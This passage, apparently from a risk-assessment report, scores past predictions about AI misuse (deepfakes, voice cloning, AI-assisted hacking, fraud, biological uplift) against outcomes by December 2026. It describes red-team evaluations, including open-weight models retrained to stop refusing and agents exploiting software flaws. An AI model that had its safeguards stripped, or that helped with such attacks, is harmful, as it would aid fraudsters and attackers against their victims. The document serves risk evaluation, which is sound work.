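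These triggers would catch the common mistake of applying a reassuring result from a model that could only answer questions to one that can act. They are less effective against changes that other people make, because someone may build a better agent around published weights years later, and the developer may never hear of it. If a new test shows that the model has become too dangerous, nobody can withdraw it. The result could only warn defenders and guide the next release.

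The decision before release therefore matters more, and the framework recommends releasing models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let selected security partners examine the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

Another of the framework's recommendations would reintroduce the drift. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest basing the amount of testing on how far a model is from the best closed models, with light checks for those well below. Because closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed the fullest testing in 2026 could qualify for light checks a year or two later with the same abilities. A developer can guard against this by including one old model, such as the best open model of 2024, in every round of tests and reporting how much each new release differs from it.

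## Why some judgments failed and others held

The table lists the main judgments from the eight cases and how each had turned out by December 2026.

| Judgment | Date | Baseline | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could enable misleading news, spam and phishing (OpenAI) | Feb 2019 | None stated | No large campaign traced to it | Alarm not borne out |
| Releasing the full GPT-2 adds little risk (OpenAI) | Nov 2019 | Smaller versions, rivals' models | No known misuse at scale | Held |
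| AI adds little to election misinformation (Simon, Altay and Mercier) | 2023 | Existing misinformation | Little visible effect in 2024 | Held for 2024 |
| An undressing app "doesn't change much" (its creator) | Jun 2019 | A trained Photoshop user | One bot made over 100,000 images by 2020 | Wrong when made |
| DALL·E 2 is safe to offer with controls (OpenAI) | Apr 2022 | None stated | No known large-scale sexual fakes | Held |
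| Releasing voice cloning to everyone removes the danger (Lyrebird) | Apr 2017 | Photo editing | Criminals use cloned voices | Wrong when made |
| Voice checks beat security questions (Lloyds) | 2023 | Security questions | No comparable fraud rates | Undecided |
| Codex does not materially help people write malware (OpenAI) | Jul 2021 | Existing security tools | No sign that the 2021 models could hack well | Held |
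| GPT-4 is no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws (OpenAI) | Feb 2024 | Non-AI tools | An agent exploited 13 of 15 flaws two months later | Wrong when made |
| AI will barely help skilled attackers move through networks (NCSC) | Jan 2024 | Attacks without AI | Agents did this in 2025 | Expired |
| Chatbots give no large advantage in planning a biological attack (RAND, OpenAI) | Early 2024 | Web search | Nothing since contradicts it for 2023 models | Held for those models |
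| Open models add little to the discovery of software flaws (Kapoor and colleagues) | Feb 2024 | Fuzzing, Metasploit | Criminals used cheap open models in 2026 | Expired |
| Open models add considerable risk from sexual images (Kapoor and colleagues) | Feb 2024 | Photoshop, closed models | Undressing sites spread | Held |

### Testing one capability at a time

OpenAI's judgment about GPT-4 and known flaws failed because attackers can give a model tools and let it try again. But tools don't make every model dangerous. GPT-4o had tools and solved none of the university-level exercises.

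A more recent judgment also rests on tests of a single capability. Mai measured how much 14 language models would help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Each test had 12 fixed requests, two for each stage of the crime from planning to expansion. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the marking scheme, and another language model marked the responses. In 88.5% of cases the model refused or gave material too generic to use in an attack. In 67.5% it offered nothing beyond what the experts thought a basic web search would provide. Mai concluded that text models gave criminals "relatively minimal uplift" through information unless the criminals worked hard to get around the safeguards.

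Those averages include models and phrasings that a criminal would soon abandon. On two open-weight models retrained to stop refusing, 22.5% of responses were ready to use, compared with 5.6% overall. At that rate, 12 requests would produce two or three usable pieces of material. The tests also did not adapt their requests to the model's replies, whereas a criminal would follow up a promising one. They covered only text, but a romance scammer can now add generated photographs and a cloned voice. Mai may well be right about information, but the result is a poor forecast of how much fraud AI will enable.

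### Asking whether an attack is new

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the discovery of software flaws, partly because attackers already had good free tools. But people still had to run those tools, interpret the results and move on to the next target, which limited how many organisations an attacker could try. By autumn 2026 agents were doing much of this work, and British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks even though the AI tools gave typical attackers "no new capability". AI had also become better at finding flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

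Some researchers saw in advance that cost would matter. In February 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* warned that AI could make previously unprofitable attacks viable at scale, and called for tests that model how real attackers behave.

Political deepfakes don't fit this pattern. A fall in the price of making them matters only if the price was stopping people, and in the 2024 elections it mostly wasn't.

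Cheaper AI also helps defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) explains that before language models, the highest visible prices for software flaws came from buyers planning attacks, who could make money directly from a rare exploit. Well-funded companies did most defensive research. AI makes it cheaper to understand unfamiliar code, reproduce a flaw and draft a fix, so smaller organisations can now do some of that work. To know whether attackers or defenders gain more, an analyst would have to compare the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw with the cost of finding it, repairing it and getting users to install the repair.

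### Threats that nobody listed

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had designed drugs with AI without considering that their software could also design poisons. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why a test that finds no danger does little to rule out this kind of oversight. Evaluators usually assume that a model adds no misuse risk if they cannot use it to carry out an attack. This assumption is safe only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safeguards. But an attacker who expects to gain a lot may put in far more effort than a company puts into a test.

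A control can stop a threat that its designers weren't thinking about. OpenAI banned uploading pictures of people to DALL·E 2 to limit misinformation, but the ban also prevented other misuse. Restricting a risky function can therefore be safer than blocking a list of forbidden uses, although it inconveniences a larger number of honest users.

### Baselines that hide skill and time

The creator of the undressing app compared it with what a trained Photoshop user could do. The right baseline was what the app's users would have done without it, and most of them would probably have made no picture.

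OpenAI's assessment of Codex had a similar weakness, since it reported no tests on beginners, but its conclusion held. An assessment with a poor baseline can be correct, but it gives little reason to expect its conclusion to hold for the next model.

### Old verdicts and new models

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* points out that people often cite capability tests in policy debates even when the researchers never meant them as risk assessments. It asks researchers either to assess real-world risk rigorously or to state that their findings cover only technical ability. Researchers should also make clear which models they tested. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI applied results from early 2023 tests of GPT-4 to "our models". The AISI trends report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025, so anyone who quotes it in December 2026 is describing models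 more than a year old.

Sometimes a judgment about older models still holds for newer ones. By 2025, chatbots outperformed most virologists on practical questions, but that summer's laboratory trial still found no large benefit for novices. Researchers know the judgment held only because they ran a new trial instead of relying on the old studies or the models' test scores.

### Did AI remove the bottleneck?

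The judgments that held mostly concerned models that left the main obstacle to misuse in place. GPT-2 and Codex were too weak to remove it. Election deepfakes were cheap to make but still needed an audience. An attacker who used a 2023 chatbot to plan a biological attack would still have had to acquire materials and do the laboratory work. By contrast, image generators removed the skill and time needed to make fake sexual images, and AI agents removed much of the labour of breaking into networks.

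This explanation is suspect because, once a harm has grown, anyone can point to whatever AI made easier and call it the bottleneck. A fairer test uses only obstacles that people identified before they knew the outcome, or at least before most of the harm occurred.

| Harm | Who identified the obstacle | Obstacle | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election misinformation | Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023 | Reaching an audience | Yes, for 2024 |
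| Fake sexual images | Casper and colleagues, 2022 | Data, time and skill | Yes, though the abuse had already begun |
| Cyberattacks | NCSC, January 2024 | Good data for training AI | No, attackers used ready-made models |
| Cyberattacks | *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, February 2025 | Cost | Yes, so far |
| Phone fraud | Mona Sedky, 2020 | Sounding like someone else, among others | Unclear |
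| Making a virus | Researchers, before the 2025 trial | Hands-on skill, such as growing cells | Mostly no, the DNA task stopped more people |

Three of the six judgments were right, two were wrong or mostly wrong, and one is unclear. Knowing that bottlenecks matter therefore helps an assessor only modestly, because it is easy to pick the wrong bottleneck.

Voice cloning is the hardest case to explain this way. It removed one of the obstacles Sedky had named, yet the FBI recorded only about $5 million in losses from fake family emergencies in 2025. Many victims may never have reported the crime, or scammers may have been limited more by finding the right grandparents or collecting the money. Choosing one of these possibilities just because losses stayed low would be circular without separate evidence for it.

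*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes a procedure that makes this kind of rescue harder. It assembles a set of representative attacks, splits each into stages, and uses data and expert interviews to find the stages that give attackers the most trouble. It also includes expert estimates of the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. An assessor could publish such a list before testing a new model. If AI then made the stage listed as hardest much cheaper and attacks did not increase, readers could see that the assessor had probably chosen the wrong stage, unless defences had also improved.

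### Could anyone have known?

Some of the failures could have been avoided without foresight, because the relevant facts were already known. Lyrebird's co-founder admitted that people still fell for doctored photographs. The creator of the undressing app mentioned the hours of tutorials. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the kind of loop that later contradicted its verdict. The speed of progress was much harder to foresee. Even AISI, which measures it, had to sharply revise its estimate for hacking ability within three months.

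Three early exercises show more directly what experts could foresee, because the participants wrote down what they expected.

#### Oxford, 2017

In February 2017, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss malicious uses of AI. After briefings on each field, they discussed threats and then defences in groups. The next day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and colleagues combined the workshop notes with their own research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveys threats that were plausible within five years. They gave no probabilities for their scenarios and said these were not definitive forecasts, so the survey can be checked only roughly.

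The main argument of "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) has held up very well. It was that AI would replace human labour in attacks, which would let more people carry them out, let existing attackers work faster, and make some neglected targets worth attacking. The paper predicted mass spear phishing by criminals who did not speak the victim's language. It also predicted that criminals would imitate voices and use AI to estimate how much a victim could pay. An extortionist used AI to make such estimates in 2025.

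"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) includes an invented story in which AI-assisted fuzzing first makes large companies and some governments safer. A year or two later, criminal gangs adopt it and infect older phones and laptops, while fully updated devices mostly resist infection. Events in 2026 followed a similar order. Anthropic gave its flaw-finding model to selected defenders in April, and by autumn criminals were using cheaper AI tools against poorly maintained systems. But these events came eight years after publication, well past the paper's five-year horizon, and on a much smaller scale than the hundreds of millions of infected devices in the story.

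Brundage and colleagues' most serious miss was a harm that had already begun. They mention that people started using face-swapping software to make pornographic videos in late 2017, but they treat this as a sign that the public might stop trusting video and do not discuss the harm to the people shown. They also offer no scenario involving biological weapons. Physical attacks, mostly with drones and robots, make up one of their survey's three main areas but played no part in the eight cases here.

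#### University College London, 2019

In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government to rank AI crimes that might occur over the next 15 years. Small groups sorted the crimes separately by harm, profit to the criminal, how easy they would be to commit, and how hard they would be to stop. Each grid had only one place at each end and several in the middle, so the groups had to pick out the extremes.

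UCL averaged the results and calculated two totals for each crime. One added ease of committing to difficulty of stopping, and the other added harm to profit. The lower total set the crime's rank, so a crime had to be both feasible and damaging to come near the top. (UCL gave the number of crimes as 18, but described 20.)

| Crime | UCL's rating | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
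| Audio and video impersonation | High (ranked first) | Criminals use it in several kinds of fraud |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Undecided, since the horizon is 2034 |
| Tailored phishing | High | Works in experiments, but criminals mostly used AI for generic email up to April 2025 |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Undecided |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | One extortionist used an agent against up to 17 organisations |
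| AI-written fake news | High | Little visible effect in the 2024 elections |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 |
| Fake sexual images | Not listed | Millions of images |

UCL was right to put impersonation first. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a British workshop in March 2025, lists fraudulent bank transfers through deepfake video among its real cases, some of which involved tens of millions of pounds. Fake news was a poorer choice, because the alarm about it was not borne out. News of GPT-2 broke during the UCL workshop and added to that alarm by making AI-written fake news seem more achievable, but the alarm about GPT-2 was not borne out either.

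UCL's list had no category for sexual images. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) later named child sexual abuse material as an area where AI-enabled crime was accelerating, along with financial crime, phishing and romance scams. UCL's treatment of stalking suggests why the category was missing. According to The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020), a summary by UCL staff, AI-assisted stalking rated low because it could not operate at scale, even though it was extremely damaging to individuals. The participants seem to have considered how many victims one criminal could reach, and overlooked that a crime with one victim at a time can still become common if a cheap app lets thousands of people commit it.

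#### The UK government, 2023

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is the easiest of the three to score because it covered only about 18 months and used standard probability terms for many of its claims. It drew on research, intelligence assessments and expert opinion.

| Claim about the period to 2025 | Stated probability | Result |
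|---|---|---|
| AI will amplify existing risks more than create new ones | None | Held |
| Less-skilled attackers will manage attacks that were beyond them | At least 95% | Held |
| AI will speed up fraud, impersonation and the making of child abuse images | 80–90% | Held, though by how much is unknown |
| AI will fully automate hacking | 25–35% | Did not happen |
| Open models will overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Did not happen |
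| Physical supply chains will still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | At least 95% | Probably held |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | None | Alarm not borne out |

The two events that did not happen are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Anyone who gives one event a 30% chance and an unrelated one 15% should expect neither to happen about 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.85). The forecast about hacking was also reassuring only briefly, since in April 2026 a model took over a simulated company network by itself.

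On supply chains, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it was still hard to assess how much material barriers hold back people seeking biological or chemical weapons. Its findings on politics are clearer. As of February 2026, real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread, while criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI in cyberattacks.

The UK government also predicted that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge. The warning is sensible but almost impossible to prove wrong.

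All three exercises predicted impersonation and better-targeted phishing, and the argument about falling costs had been published by 2018. So an assessor in 2024 could have known to look at cost. The early exercises were much less useful for predicting when a harm would arrive or who the victims would be. Only the 2023 forecast listed child abuse images, and by then people were already making them with AI.

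### Why the scores are not a failure rate

The eight cases are not a random sample. People remember judgments that failed or caused an argument, and hardly anyone writes about a routine release that led to no trouble. Suppose 100 developers each judge that their model adds little risk, and ten are wrong. If people later remember all ten failures but only five of the 90 successes, two-thirds of the remembered judgments will be failures. The judgments are also not independent. OpenAI made or shared in six of the 13 judgments in the table, so the table partly reflects one company's habits.

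Hindsight also affects the labels. Now that agents are good at hacking, the loop in OpenAI's 2023 report looks like an obvious warning, but at the time it was one experiment among many, and GPT-4 did badly in it. For a fairer test, researchers could collect obscure judgments, some that held and some that failed, give experts only the evidence available at the time, and ask which judgments were sound.

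Assessments need checking for false alarms as well as missed dangers, because an assessor who always raised the alarm would never miss a danger. The UK government warned in 2023 that disproportionate public anxiety could stop people from adopting AI and prevent some of its benefits. A false alarm can also weaken security. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* argues that defenders need open-weight models because they cannot safely depend on a few companies for access, price and the ability to inspect what they use. If a government restricted open models because of an exaggerated danger, defenders would lose them, while criminals could keep the copies they already had.

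### Which checks catch which mistakes

An expiry date is the easiest check to add. If OpenAI had marked its early-2023 tests of GPT-4 as valid for six months, it could not have used them in February 2024 to describe its current models without testing again. Khlaaf and colleagues did something similar for Codex when they made continuous testing a condition of their rating. But an expiry date does not help with a judgment that is wrong from the start, such as Lyrebird's.

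Tracking prices, including the price of people's time, would have exposed the mistake about the undressing app. For hacking, a tester could record every few months how much it costs to break into the same simulated network, including failed attempts and human supervision. But price tracking alone would have raised a false alarm about election deepfakes, so the tester also needs to say beforehand why a lower price would lead to more harm.

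Testing models together with other tools would probably have corrected the verdict on GPT-4 and known flaws. Such tests could not have revealed everything about Stable Diffusion at its release, because the technique for adapting image models to one person appeared a few weeks later. The tests therefore need repeating as new tools appear.

Counting incidents works best for harms that are already common, such as sexual deepfakes, and only if the counting method stays the same from year to year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

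Incident counts also come late, because the harm has to happen first. The UK government has tried to identify risks earlier by mapping the products on sale, including undressing apps, voice cloners and chatbots. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that developers monitor modified versions on public hosting sites and look for patterns of abuse on similar commercial services. Assessors can't wait for enough biological attacks to show a trend, so they have to rely on controlled trials and forecasts.

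None of these checks would have alerted Urbina's team, who noticed the threat only when a conference asked them to speak about misuse. Other developers could prompt the same thinking by asking people outside their field how they would misuse a new tool.
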